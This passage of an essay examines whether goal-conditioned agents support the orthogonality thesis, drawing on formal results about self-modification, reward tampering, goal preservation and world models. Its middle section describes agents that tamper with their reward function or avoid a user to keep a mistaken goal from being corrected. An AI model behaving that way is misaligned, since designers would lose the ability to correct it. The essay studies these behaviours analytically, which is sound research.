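complexity of fixed agent ≤ complexity of π + complexity of g\* + a constant

As in Taylor's formula, no term depends on how well the policy suits the goal. But the inequality also holds for a policy that stores a thousand unrelated routines, one for each goal. The first term is then huge, and it includes what each goal requires without showing it separately.

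Shapira's *Goal completeness is like Turing completeness for AGI* calls an AI "goal-complete" if it takes an arbitrary goal as input and effectively steers the future towards it. It compares this generality to that of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Fixing the goal would then be like loading one program and locking the machine. A commenter objects that, averaged over every mathematically possible goal, all methods of optimisation do equally badly, so a superintelligence does no better than random actions. Most of those goals would specify the position of every atom in the universe. Shapira replies that the term is meant to describe broad competence in practice. Either way, fixing the input produces a capable single-goal agent only for goals that the AI could already pursue well.

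Under Armstrong's informal definition, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The fixed robot meets this definition if it delivers a cup from the hall, from the bedroom and from behind a closed door. That would not show that the cup is its final goal, because an employee who makes ice cream wherever the company sends them also meets the definition and may be doing it only for the money.

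Agents drop instrumental goals once those goals stop serving a further end. As Yudkowsky writes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, people usually don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. Similarly, the employee stops making ice cream when the wages stop. But the robot still fetches cups even though its reward stopped when training ended, because the finished policy chooses actions without receiving any reward. In this respect, the robot is less like an employee than the comparison with Armstrong's corporation suggests.

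### One objective behind all the requests

The main objection to the argument concerns what training changes and what it leaves alone. The designers of a goal-conditioned agent choose a single objective, average success at whatever goal the input specifies, and training adjusts the policy to increase it. The goal is part of what the agent observes. With the enlarged state from the previous section, the reward is one fixed function:

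R((s, g), a) = r(s, a, g)

On this description, the robot has learned to do the same thing in a thousand situations, which is to satisfy the request. It turns left for a cup and right for a sock just as it goes forward when a door is open and stops when the door is shut. Changing g changes the request but not the objective that shaped the robot.

A taxi driver can reach ten thousand addresses, and the passenger chooses which. This shows that one person with one set of motives can go to many places, but not that people with ten thousand different purposes in life would all make equally good drivers. To learn whether motives affect how well people drive, a researcher would have to compare drivers with different motives.

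The thousand requests give the experimenter a sample of only one final goal. On one version of convergence, every highly capable agent ends up with the same final goal, to satisfy whatever instruction it receives. If that were true, a capable goal-conditioned agent would succeed at all thousand requests, just as it would if the strong thesis were true. By the law of likelihood, its success would therefore not favor either hypothesis over the other.

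An agent can choose which goals to practice in training without having a reason to prefer any of them. In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) let an agent choose its own goals without any external reward. It learned to solve tasks about as quickly as agents whose goals came from outside, but they note that it "does not value any goals higher than others".

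In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist similarly argues that skills which serve many subgoals are not evidence that an agent has a fixed final goal. A capable AI may play chess, write proofs and work out what people are thinking, and each skill has its own aim. Knowing that it should maximise paperclips would not help the AI win at chess. Many writers assume that such an AI also has an outer layer, which nostalgebraist calls a "wrapper", that holds one permanent goal and decides when to use each skill. Humans apply general skills to many aims without such a layer, and they often don't mind when their goals change.

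This does not contradict the strong thesis, which is about what is possible, whereas the essay is about what training is likely to produce. But an agent that moves easily from one subgoal to another may never have had a permanent goal, so its flexibility does not show that one could be added without extra difficulty.

### Whether fixing the input answers the objection

Defenders of the construction can point out that every trained agent was shaped by an objective, including a robot that practised only on cups. If that history prevents the fixed many-goal robot from having the cup as its final goal, it prevents the cup specialist too, and then no trained agent could be evidence about final goals. If the two robots would also choose the same action in every possible state, nothing either does could show that one wants the cup and the other does not.

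Training did not cover "every possible state", because the goal stayed the same throughout each episode and no action could change it. "Bring the cup" and "satisfy the goal input" therefore always recommended the same action. That would change if the owner or the robot could switch the goal with a dial. A robot that cares about cups has a reason to keep the dial on "cup", while one that cares about satisfying the input might prefer a goal that is easier to satisfy.

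In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analyse what ideal agents would do if they could rewrite their own goals. They compare three types of agent, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic, that differ in how they evaluate their future. Suppose the robot has ten errands left today and usually delivers the cup on eight out of ten. Before it starts, it can turn its dial from "bring a cup" to "stand still", a goal it would achieve every time.

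| Agent | How it scores its future | Score if it leaves the dial | Score if it turns the dial | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whichever goal it will have at the time | 8 | 10 | Turns the dial |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will keep acting on that goal | 8 | 8 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | By its present goal, taking into account how its behaviour will change | 8 | 0 | Leaves the dial alone |

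With the dial sealed, all three robots deliver the same eight cups, so their scores on the task cannot show which of them has a lasting commitment to cups.

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Adopting a goal that every outcome fully satisfies is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent may or may not change its goal, because the change doesn't affect its calculations. A realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will only turn itself into versions that also act optimally by its original goal. The proof is by contradiction. If a new version would act worse by that goal, keeping the old one would have scored higher, so an optimal agent would not have chosen the change.

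The theorem about realistic agents helps the strong thesis because it doesn't depend on the goal. An ideal paperclip maximiser of this design would be as loyal to paperclips as an ideal benevolent agent would be to people. But the theorem also shows that this loyalty comes from how the agent evaluates its future, which is separate from its goal and its skill.

Agents trained by the standard methods may well lack this feature. The learning rule from the previous section uses the same g for the reward just received and for everything that follows, so the agent values the future as if it would keep its present goal whatever happens, as an ignorant agent does. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) suggests that methods of this type, known as Q-learning, may naturally ignore future changes to the reward. A related method called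 SARSA learns from the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one available, and the paper suggests that some versions of it may take such changes into account.

They illustrate the difference with a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also change the reward function itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reward maximiser uses the tiles to make both objects valuable and collects both. An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward function and anticipates changes to it avoids the user, leaves the tiles alone and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that judges the same way but ignores future changes also leaves the tiles alone, but it doesn't avoid the user,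 so its reward function gets corrected and it collects diamonds as its designers intended.

The last two agents start with the same reward function and each acts optimally by its own standard, but only one protects its goal. Everitt and colleagues attach conditions to these results, including that the reward function must not itself affect the outside world. Without that condition, an agent may want to change its goal to convince others that it will cooperate, as in the counterexamples of Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström.

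Fixing the input therefore answers part of the objection. The agent behaves as if it had one goal for as long as nothing can change the input, but this does not make it an agent that would choose to keep that goal.

### Keeping a goal and passing it on

Yudkowsky's strong form covers this further ability, since any extra effort an agent needs to stay loyal to its goal counts against the thesis. On Arbital, he applies the same rule to the question of what kind of successor would want to pursue the goal. Extra effort that was the same for every goal would count less against the thesis, because it would not favour one goal over another.

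The usual argument that an agent will protect its final goal uses the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered. If someone offered him a pill that would make him want to kill, he would refuse it, because he foresees that more people would die if he took it. In the same way, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become benevolent, because there would then be fewer paperclips. Gandhi reasons like a realistic agent, since he evaluates the future by his present values and foresees how the pill would change his behaviour.

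In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires this kind of loyalty. A critic in the online discussion of the paper simplifies one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose the goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button, so she loses the goal and stops. On the paper's account, she is never irrational about means, because she no longer has the goal by the time she fails to paint. The critic replies that keeping the goal was a necessary means to a blue wall, so Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button.

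The answer seems to depend on what Marian cares about. If she wants the wall to be blue, the critic is right, since her choice left it unfinished. If she only wants to succeed at whatever goal she has at the time, she lost nothing. A commenter in the same discussion writes the two cases as formulas. Both add up the value of future outcomes, but the first uses the agent's current values and the second uses the values it will have at each later time. Requests are more like the second case. If a good household robot is halfway to the cup when its owner says "sock", it turns round, and nobody thinks it has failed.

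Southan also points out in the discussion that if an AI keeps its goal because it cannot change it, its steadiness is not evidence about whether rational agents preserve their goals. This applies directly to the fixed input, as in a robot with a sealed dial.

It is also unclear how the fixed robot would behave over long periods. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 moves away counts for about 0.00004 of an immediate one, so a robot that moves once a second would give almost no weight to anything 17 minutes away. And if every practice episode ended when the cup arrived, the robot would have had no training in what to do next. The owner can restart it to get another cup, much as Armstrong's designers start a new copy each morning, but then the owner maintains the goal from day to day.

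No goal-conditioned agent described so far has had the chance to build a successor. In Arbital's article on instrumental goals, Yudkowsky argues that a competent agent would not create helpers that hoard resources, even if they used 5 per cent less computation than helpers that share its goal, because the hoarders would never give the resources back.

Some existing learning systems show what the difficulty might look like. *A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) describes methods in which a planner breaks a distant goal into intermediate ones and hands them to a goal-conditioned policy. That policy typically tries to reach the current goal as quickly as possible, without regard to the next. A robot that rushes to a closed door with both hands full has reached its intermediate goal but can't open the door. The planner has the final goal and the policy takes orders, which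 is close to a working version of Armstrong's corporation. However, the planner stays in charge throughout, so it never has to create an agent that would keep the final goal unsupervised.

Theorists have studied the harder problem with mathematical models of agents that reason about their successors. According to Arbital, by early 2017 some modelled agents could reflect on themselves and keep their preferences, and none of these models required a particular goal. The models needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions the agents considered. If a proposition of size n takes 2 to the power of 2<sup>n</sup> steps, size 5 takes about four billion steps and size 6 about 18 billion billion. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who thinks only benevolent agents can be efficient must explain why researchers could speed up the calculation for a benevolent agent but not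 for one that wants paperclips.

Christiano agrees that agents with unlimited computing power are probably orthogonal, but points out that this has no bearing on efficiency. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, and it might need constant effort to stop the ones that are good at spreading from crowding out the ones that serve its goal. An agent with simple values, such as expanding its own influence, might be able to let them spread and save the effort. If so, how much effort an agent needs to keep serving its goal would depend on the goal. Another commenter similarly says that the Gandhi's pill argument gives agents a reason to try to keep their goals, but doesn't show that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so.

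### The premise that the argument needs

The step from pursuing goals on request to having them as final goals therefore needs another premise, roughly that for every tractable goal, if some agent can pursue it skilfully on request, then some agent can have it as a final goal, keep it and build successors that share it, with no less skill and no disadvantage that other goals would avoid.

The premise is plausible. The aliens' offer and the long chain of means suggest that changing an agent's final goal leaves most of its thinking unchanged. The theorem on realistic agents shows that loyalty to a goal need not depend on the goal's content, at least for ideal agents. Christiano's competing internal processes are a possible exception, but nobody has shown that they exist or that they would favour some goals over others. Much of the support is theoretical, though, and the theory is weakest on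 efficiency, which distinguishes the strong thesis from the weak one.

Goal-conditioned agents support the first part of the premise. They show that a fixed goal can direct a general skill for about as long as a training episode, if the goal is within the policy's range. They provide almost no evidence about keeping a goal or passing it on, because their designers gave them no opportunity to do either.

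Researchers could test part of what is missing by placing a dial that sets the agent's goal inside the agent's environment. They would train separate agents to protect different settings of the dial while still achieving the goals those settings specify, then measure how much extra training the protection required or how much it reduced performance. Similar results for every goal would favour the strong thesis over efficiency loss. The evidence would favour efficiency loss if, among goals that are equally hard to achieve, some were consistently harder to protect under every design tried.

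## The theorem that broad competence requires a model usable for any goal

Most of the goal-conditioned agents described so far have no built-in world model, and researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs one. In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps observing and reacting can do without an internal one. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that one broad kind of competence requires a world model. If an agent does well enough at a varied set of simple goals, its behaviour contains the information needed to predict the results of its actions, whether or not its designers gave it a model. That information could serve any goal, so the theorem is the strongest formal support for inferring that an agent's skill is separable from its goals because it can pursue many of them.

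### Environments, goals and failure rates

The theorem's environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probability P<sub>ss′</sub>(a) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. If a push opens the sticking kitchen door in the robot's flat seven times in ten, the transition from "closed door" to "open door" under the action "push" has a probability of 0.7. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the full state, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of every transition probability, with a limit on each estimate's error.

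Richens and colleagues build goals from sequences of sub-goals. Each sub-goal specifies states or actions that should occur now, at the next step, or eventually. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth, n. A goal can also offer alternative sequences, in which case its depth is that of the longest one. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot should look for an engineer if the repair is difficult and attempt the repair if engineers are hard to find.

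The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

This must hold for every goal up to depth n. If the best possible agent achieves some goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time. Like Yudkowsky's condition on the strong thesis, this comparison doesn't penalize the agent for a goal's outward difficulty.

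### How the first action reveals a probability

Theorem 1 covers goal-conditioned agents that always respond in the same way to the same goal and history. If such an agent has a failure rate of at most δ on all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, then its policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

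The proof is a procedure for extracting the estimate. An observer wants to learn how often the kitchen door opens when pushed, but can only give the robot goals and watch what it does first. The observer gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. The robot succeeds if it beeps, then pushes the closed door ten times and the door opens at most k times. It also succeeds if it flashes its lamp, then pushes the closed door ten times and the door opens more than k times. After each push, it can take any route back to the closed door.

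The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so after it beeps or flashes, the outcome depends only on chance. It uses what it knows about the door only to choose that first action. The probabilities below follow from the binomial distribution for a door that opens 70 per cent of the time.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | First action if δ = 0 | First action if δ = 0.5 |
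|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Flash | Flash |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Flash | Either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Beep | Either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Beep | Beep |

The observer raises k one step at a time and notes where the robot first changes from flashing to beeping. A perfect robot changes at 7, and 7 out of 10 gives the correct estimate of 0.7. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less likely alternative if that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. It could change at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

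More attempts give a finer estimate. In N attempts, the number of openings typically differs from its average by about √(NP(1 − P)). If the robot switched much farther from the average than that, it would be choosing an alternative too unlikely to be consistent with its failure rate. Dividing this distance by N gives the error in the probability. Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for pushing the closed door and one for the result, and the beep or flash adds another, so N attempts make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, which explains the 2 and the n − 1 in the bound.

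For a probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| Depth n | Attempts | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

At a depth of 101, an agent with half the best possible success rate reveals the probability almost as accurately as a perfect agent does. An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001 reveals as much as a perfect agent does at depth 101. The bound is weaker for rare events. If the door opens once in 100 pushes, the error at depth 101 can reach 0.014 even for a perfect agent. That is more than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the door as permanently shut.

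### A million goals without a model

At n = 1 the bound divides by zero, so it gives no information. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about agents whose goals concern only the state that follows their first action. Even if such an agent is perfect at every one of these goals, its policy can't be used to bound any transition probability.

Suppose the robot has to open the door with its next action, and it pushes instead of pulling. If pushing and pulling work equally well, either choice is perfect, whether the door opens in 1 of 100 tries or in 99. The observer cannot rule out that the options are equally good, for this or any other choice the robot makes.

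In a world with 20 states, there are more than a million sets of states that such a goal could specify. An agent could therefore pursue a million goals perfectly without its choices determining the exact value of any probability. Having many goals does not by itself require an agent to have a model. Theorem 1 relies on sequences, in which the agent has to judge how often something will happen over many attempts.

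Neither theorem covers an errand like "eventually deliver the cup", which has a depth of 1 but doesn't have to succeed at once. Because the definition of success has no time limit and the robot can reach every state from every other, a robot that wanders at random will eventually deliver the cup and score perfectly. Many of the goals that engineers give to trained agents are single achievements of this sort, and succeeding at even hundreds of them does not meet the condition of Theorem 1.

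### Recovering a model from an imperfect agent

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. They then queried each agent with goals of increasing depth and compared the extracted probabilities with the true ones.

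With 500 steps of experience, the estimates were wrong by about 0.16 on average, even with the deepest goals. With 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.07 when the goals involved up to 10 attempts at a transition, and 0.03 when they involved up to 600.

At every depth and every amount of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and Theorem 1 guarantees nothing at that rate. The procedure still worked, and as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, the average error fell at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case. So the result may hold for agents that do well on average but fail completely at some goals, as most real agents do.

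However, each of these agents had already built a world model from its experience and used it to plan. The procedure recovered that model without looking inside the agent, which shows that an observer can infer an agent's model from its choices. The experiment provides no evidence about whether an agent designed without a world model comes to have one, so the argument that it does rests entirely on the proof.

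### Agents that choose at random or cannot see

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of the theorem's assumptions. The first is that the agent never chooses at random. A robot that chose between beeping and flashing by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, and the guarantee is weaker. For a probability of 0.5 and 50 attempts, the limit on the error rises from 0.07 to 0.11 for a perfect agent, and from 0.09 to 0.18 for one with δ = 0.4.

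The other assumption is that the agent sees the full state. Cifuentes proves that the result for randomised agents also holds if the agent sees only part of the state, or nothing useful at all. A blindfolded robot can't tell whether it has reached the door, but if it moves at random it will sooner or later push the closed door as many times as the goal requires, so it can achieve its goal without noticing. The first decision is still the only one for which it needs knowledge.

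This extension requires the goals to refer to the true states of the world, not to what the agent observes. If everything looks the same to the agent and its goals concern only how things look, it can achieve them perfectly while knowing nothing. The extension also requires that there be no penalty for taking a long time. With such a penalty, random wandering would no longer be good enough, and Cifuentes notes that the result might fail.

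Cifuentes also requires less competence of the agent. The goal "at most 25 openings in 50 attempts", written out in full, is a list of more than 600 trillion acceptable sequences. Cifuentes replaces it with a choice between two sequences, one in which the door opens r times in a row and one in which it stays shut s times in a row. For the sticking door, three openings in a row (34 per cent) are likelier than one failure (30 per cent), but four in a row (24 per cent) are not. By varying r and s, an observer can again work out the probability that the door opens. For agents that don't randomise and have a failure rate below 0.5, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the general bound in Theorem 1.

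### Knowledge that serves any goal

The argument from many goals depends on the premise that an agent's knowledge of the world remains useful when its goal changes, and the theorem directly supports this premise. Knowing that the kitchen door opens seven times in ten is as useful to a robot that fetches cups as to one whose goal is to keep everybody out of the kitchen. With the full set of probabilities, a planner could in principle find a good policy for any well-defined goal without further experience. Although Theorem 1 assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, its proof uses only about n either-or goals for each transition, so an agent that is good at those has enough information for all the others.

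The model is neutral between goals partly by definition, since transition probabilities are facts about the environment and an accurate estimate of them could hardly depend on what anyone wants. The theorem adds that a broadly competent agent must have such an estimate.

The theorem strengthens Armstrong's argument from the oracle, which assumed a system that accurately predicts the results of decisions. In a world that meets the theorem's conditions, anyone who has a broadly competent agent can extract such a predictor from it, at least for single steps, and attach it to a planner with some other goal G. Critics who accept that the first agent exists therefore cannot argue that an agent for G would lack the necessary knowledge. They have to argue that the obstacle lies in planning, or in having and keeping G as a final goal. This removes one possible reason for believing in incompleteness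 or efficiency loss. The theorem does not bear on convergence, since agents that end up with the same final goal could all have excellent models.

An agent with a single goal carries much less information about its world. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove that an observer who knows nothing about a world with n states and m actions gains exactly n × log₂ m bits by learning which policy is best there for some reward. A policy assigns one of m actions to each of n states, so there are m<sup>n</sup> policies, and each is best in an equal share of all possible worlds. For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the gain is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of that world lists 2,000 probabilities.

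The figure is the same for every non-constant reward that depends only on the state. By this measure, the best possible paperclip maker and the best possible sock fetcher know the same amount about their world, though not the same things. This slightly supports the strong thesis, because no goal of this kind requires more knowledge than another on average. The result holds only for perfect agents without memory, and because it averages over possible worlds, one goal could still require more knowledge than another in a particular world.

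### New goals and new environments

In the strong thesis, the goal varies while the world stays the same, but an agent may also have to cope with changes in the world. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, a record of which variables influence which others. Richens and colleagues combine the two results and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

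Suppose the cat is usually in the kitchen when the kitchen light is on. Perhaps the cat likes the light, or a motion sensor turns the light on when the cat walks in. Both arrangements can produce the same transition probabilities, so a robot that has no control over the light can plan perfectly for any goal involving the light or the cat without knowing which is the cause. Then somebody tapes down the switch so that the light stays on all night. If the cat likes the light, the kitchen is now a good place to look for it, but if the cat was triggering the sensor, the light no longer indicates where the cat is. The robot needs some causal knowledge to plan after this change, although it needed none to pursue a new goal before it.

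This helps the strong thesis, since changing goals is less demanding than adapting to changes in the environment. But Richens and Everitt show only that the agent must know the causes of things that affect its own goal. A robot that adapts to every possible change while fetching cups must understand what determines where cups end up, but it may know nothing about socks. Their proof also covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, such as classifying an image, but a robot that moves cups does alter its environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that alter the environment.

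In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that faces both kinds of change and isn't told which environment it is in. For example, two flats might have identical halls, with the kitchen on the left in one and on the right in the other. If a robot does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory must differ between the two halls. It need not remember differences that never affect what it should do. Yamin and colleagues also prove that an observer could decode the results of the agent's actions from its memory, but their proof requires the added assumption that the memory is good enough to evaluate an extra set of goals that test those results one step at a time. How much an agent must know about its world thus depends on which goals it has to serve.

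### From information to skill

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem establishes that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In an extreme case, a robot could consist of an enormous list with a separate routine for each of the observer's goals. For the kitchen door, its first actions are "flash" up to k = 6 and "beep" from k = 7. The observer extracts the correct figure of 0.7, but nothing in the robot represents this figure. The robot can't act on a request that isn't on the list.

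The theorem therefore does not rule out that the agent is a collection of unrelated policies, which was the initial threat to the argument from many goals. It shows that even such a collection, taken as a whole, must contain the information in a world model. An engineer could extract that model and build a planner around it. This is enough to show that someone could build an agent for another goal, but not that the existing agent could switch to it.

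Even an agent that consults its model may plan badly. Someone who has read the rules of chess has a perfect model of how the pieces move, which can be used for winning or for losing, but may still be a terrible player. The work of finding good moves is part of the goal's outward difficulty, so it doesn't count against the strong thesis. But the strong thesis also concerns efficiency, and the theorem's measure of competence leaves out both computing time and the number of steps the agent takes. An agent could have a failure rate of zero for all its goals even if it had fast, practised routines for some and had to search laboriously for others that are no harder.

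The theorem also does not address the agent's own ends. Goals are given to the agent as inputs, and an agent is defined only by how often it achieves them. A robot that cares about cups would give the observer the same answers about the door as one that cares about following instructions.

### Competence as an assumption

A defender of the strong thesis wants to show that an agent that is good at some goals could be equally good at others. Theorem 1 assumes a limited form of the run-time claim, because it starts from an agent that falls short by at most δ on every goal up to depth n. The proof uses a shorter list of goals, which weakens the assumption, but the list must still cover every transition the observer wants to learn about. The 20-state world has up to 500 possible transitions. The list also contains goals that people don't ordinarily set. They ask a household robot to fetch cups,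 but not to make a door stick at least 14 times in 50. Harwood and colleagues call this class of goals unnatural for a similar reason.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent is competent everywhere. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions based only on the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which the agent fails more often than that. Their proof chains copies of one errand together. If a robot achieves 95 per cent of the best possible success rate on a single errand and handles every repetition in the same way, it achieves less than half of the best possible rate on 14 in a row. This undermines the idea that an imperfect agent could meet the bound at every depth and so yield an ever more accurate model. It affects the result at a given depth less, because the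 observer's goals require almost no skill after the first action.

Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's model one transition at a time. If the agent passes the tests for a transition, their theorem guarantees that the probability extracted for it is accurate to within a tighter limit than before. In their example with 100 attempts, the limit on the error falls from about 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent. However, the tester must already know the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether the agent has passed. Without that knowledge, the tester may misread the agent's behaviour. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is always a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. If the robot keeps pushing a door that never opens, an observer can't tell whether it is wrong about the door or bad at planning.

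They also tested their method in a 625-cell maze, using an agent that had learned about the maze from a limited number of random steps. They placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed certification, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often went round in circles when its goal was to write on the paper.

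The agent failed at writing because it had learned less about the places where the pen and paper lay, not because writing was inherently harder. If the researchers had swapped the objects, the agent would presumably have had trouble with the door instead. The gaps in its model came from where it had happened to wander, so this failure gives no reason to think that some ends suit intelligence better than others. But when an agent learns by pursuing goals, those goals affect where it goes and what it learns, and its model may leave out whatever they did not require.

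## The reply that interchangeability ends where the training goals end

An agent that does well on a thousand goals may have learned something much narrower than how to pursue goals in general. Suppose the household robot has practised reaching for cups along a one-metre shelf. It can now reach a thousand positions a millimetre apart, or a million if we divide the shelf more finely. Counting more positions doesn't widen the range of goals the robot can pursue, because each one lies between others that it has practised.

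A critic of the strong thesis can say the same about any agent whose training goals all come from one distribution. The agent's success shows that it can interpolate within a family of goals, but the thesis covers every tractable goal. Most of those lie outside the family, and training never corrects the agent's performance on them.

According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a policy that takes its goal as an input separates achieving outcomes from the reward, so it is likely to generalise better to unseen goals than one that copies an expert pursuing one reward. That may well be right, but a policy could generalise better than an imitator of one expert and still generalise poorly.

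### Performance as an average over rewards

Ollivier puts the critic's point in mathematical form. As in forward-backward methods, the agent turns a reward function r into a code z and follows the matching policy π<sub>z</sub>. Its performance is

E<sub>r∼β</sub> [ V<sub>r</sub>(π<sub>z</sub>) ], with z = Φ(r)

Here V<sub>r</sub>(π) is the expected total discounted reward of policy π under r, and Φ is the rule that turns rewards into codes. The prior β is an assumption about which rewards the agent will face and how often. It serves as the goal distribution, extended to rewards of any kind. Designers usually don't know what users will ask for, so they have to guess β or rely on a training method that implicitly favours some rewards.

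With unlimited memory, the designers could use each reward function as its own code and store the best policy for every one. With a finite set of codes, some rewards must share one. Ollivier proves that the best possible agent then follows, for each code, the policy that is optimal for the average of the rewards sharing that code, weighted by the prior. This follows because a fixed policy visits the same states whatever the reward, so its average return under several rewards equals its return under the average reward.

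In the earlier example of the flat with a hall, a kitchen and a bedroom, suppose the robot's code has room for two numbers, one for the reward per step in the kitchen and one for the reward per step in the bedroom. The owner makes two kinds of request.

| Request | Hall | Kitchen | Bedroom | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the pan | 0 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Wait for a parcel, or failing that watch the pan | 3 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |

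The robot can't tell these requests apart. If the owner asks it to watch the pan nine times in ten, the average reward is 0.3 in the hall and 1 in the kitchen, so the best policy is to stay in the kitchen. After the first few steps, the robot earns 1 per step on either request, which is the maximum for the pan but only a third of what it could earn for the parcel. If the owner asks for the parcel nine times in ten, the average reward in the hall rises to 2.7. The robot then waits in the hall whatever the owner says, and earns nothing when the request is to watch the pan.

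With the original frequencies, a robot that split its time evenly between the two rooms would do worse on average than one that stayed in the kitchen, earning 0.65 per step instead of 1. Ollivier points out that uncertainty about the reward never makes the best agent hedge, because the objective is only the average reward. To avoid terrible results on single requests, designers would have to add a penalty for variation.

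The prior also determines which distinctions are worth including in the code. Ollivier works out the extreme case of a one-number code, assuming that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that it values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. If every state has its own reward, drawn from a bell curve, the best code compares the rewards at just two states, and the agent goes to the better one. In a flat with a thousand floor squares, it would ignore 998 of them. If each task is instead to reach a single square, that code is nearly useless, because it represents 998 of the possible targets identically. A different one-number code would work perfectly, by giving each square its own number. So an agent can do as well as its code allows under one prior and very badly under another, even with the same body and environment.

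A better design may not avoid the problem. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) divides the error of such agents into three sources: the agent may fail to find the right policy among those it has learned, its code may misdescribe the reward, and its learned forecasts may be inaccurate. Some designs remove one source altogether. Forward-backward methods, for instance, don't assume that the reward has any particular form. But in the paper's comparison of designs in a grid world with 104 states, the total errors were similar, and the designs differed mainly in where the error came from.

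The critic should not conclude that an agent lacks a skill whenever it serves a request badly. The robot in the example could walk to the hall perfectly well. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove a bound that separates the two problems:

shortfall ≤ (difference in where the two policies spend their time) × (largest error in the reward)

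The two policies are the one the code selects and the best one for the true reward. If the code misdescribes the reward but still selects the best policy, the first factor is zero and the error does no harm.

The usual way of choosing a code fits the reward as closely as possible over all recorded states. Most of those states have low rewards, so the fit can be worst at the few with high rewards. Tu and colleagues adjust the code to make high-reward states stand out, without changing the trained agent. In one maze, this raised a forward-backward agent's success rate from 77.5 to 88.8 per cent. The adjustment helped on most tasks but made a few results worse, including one for the same agent in another maze. Some of the failures that looked like missing skill therefore came from a code that conveyed the request poorly.

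### Goals that require joining recordings

The clearest experimental version of the reply concerns agents that learn from recordings of earlier behaviour and never practise. The simplest such agent is an imitator. Its training program picks a moment in a recording, takes some later state from the same recording as the goal, and teaches the agent to choose the action recorded at that moment.

Suppose some recordings go from the bedroom to the kitchen and others from the kitchen to the hall. Together they contain every step from the bedroom to the hall. But no recording starts in the bedroom and ends in the hall, so the imitator was never trained on that pairing of start and goal. Researchers call the ability to handle such pairings combinatorial generalisation, or "stitching".

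Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, use a definition of the gap from earlier work by Ghugare and colleagues:

gap = average success on goals from the same recording − average success on goals reachable by switching between recordings

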